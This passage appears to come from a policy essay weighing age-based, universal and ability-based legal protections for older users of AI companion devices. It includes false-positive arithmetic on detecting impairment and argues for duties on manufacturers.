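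The objection to an age-based rule is that age is a poor guide to who needs help. The experiments on automation found small and inconsistent differences between age groups. If one in ten people over 75 couldn't recognise a dangerous instruction, a rule for everyone over 75 would apply to nine people who don't need it for each person who does, and it would miss a man of 60 with early dementia. Such a rule could also humiliate people. Some already take off their alarms before meeting friends, and owners may stop using a device that implies they are incompetent.

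How much this matters depends on the protection. In this example, the rule does more good than harm only if the person who needs it gains more than ten times what each user loses. A short daily notice could easily meet that condition. Requiring a relative's approval for every payment might not, especially since a second monitor also takes away some of the user's privacy.

A rule that restricts companies without restricting older people largely avoids the charge of paternalism. Article 5 stops a company from exploiting an 80-year-old but leaves her free to buy a companion and talk to it all night. Lawmakers can also avoid stigma by protecting everyone, as New York does with its notice. But universal rules have drawbacks too, such as the hurt that disclaimers caused some of Shi and colleagues' participants.

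Protection could instead depend on a person's abilities. People could choose extra checks while their memory is good, which respects their wishes, but many people with dementia don't know that they need help. A company could try to detect impairment from repeated questions or confused messages. If 5% of users were impaired, and the software detected 80% of them but also wrongly flagged 10% of the others, only about 30% of the people it flagged would be impaired. The rest would be healthy people wrongly labeled as confused, perhaps after the software had analyzed their private conversations.

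The strongest case is for duties on manufacturers and inexpensive protections that apply to everyone. Taking a decision away from an older person requires evidence about that person's abilities, not just their age. These limits do not justify giving a private buyer fewer safeguards than a care company's client. Lawmakers could close that gap without an age limit by requiring the manufacturer to monitor any high-risk device that has no deployer.
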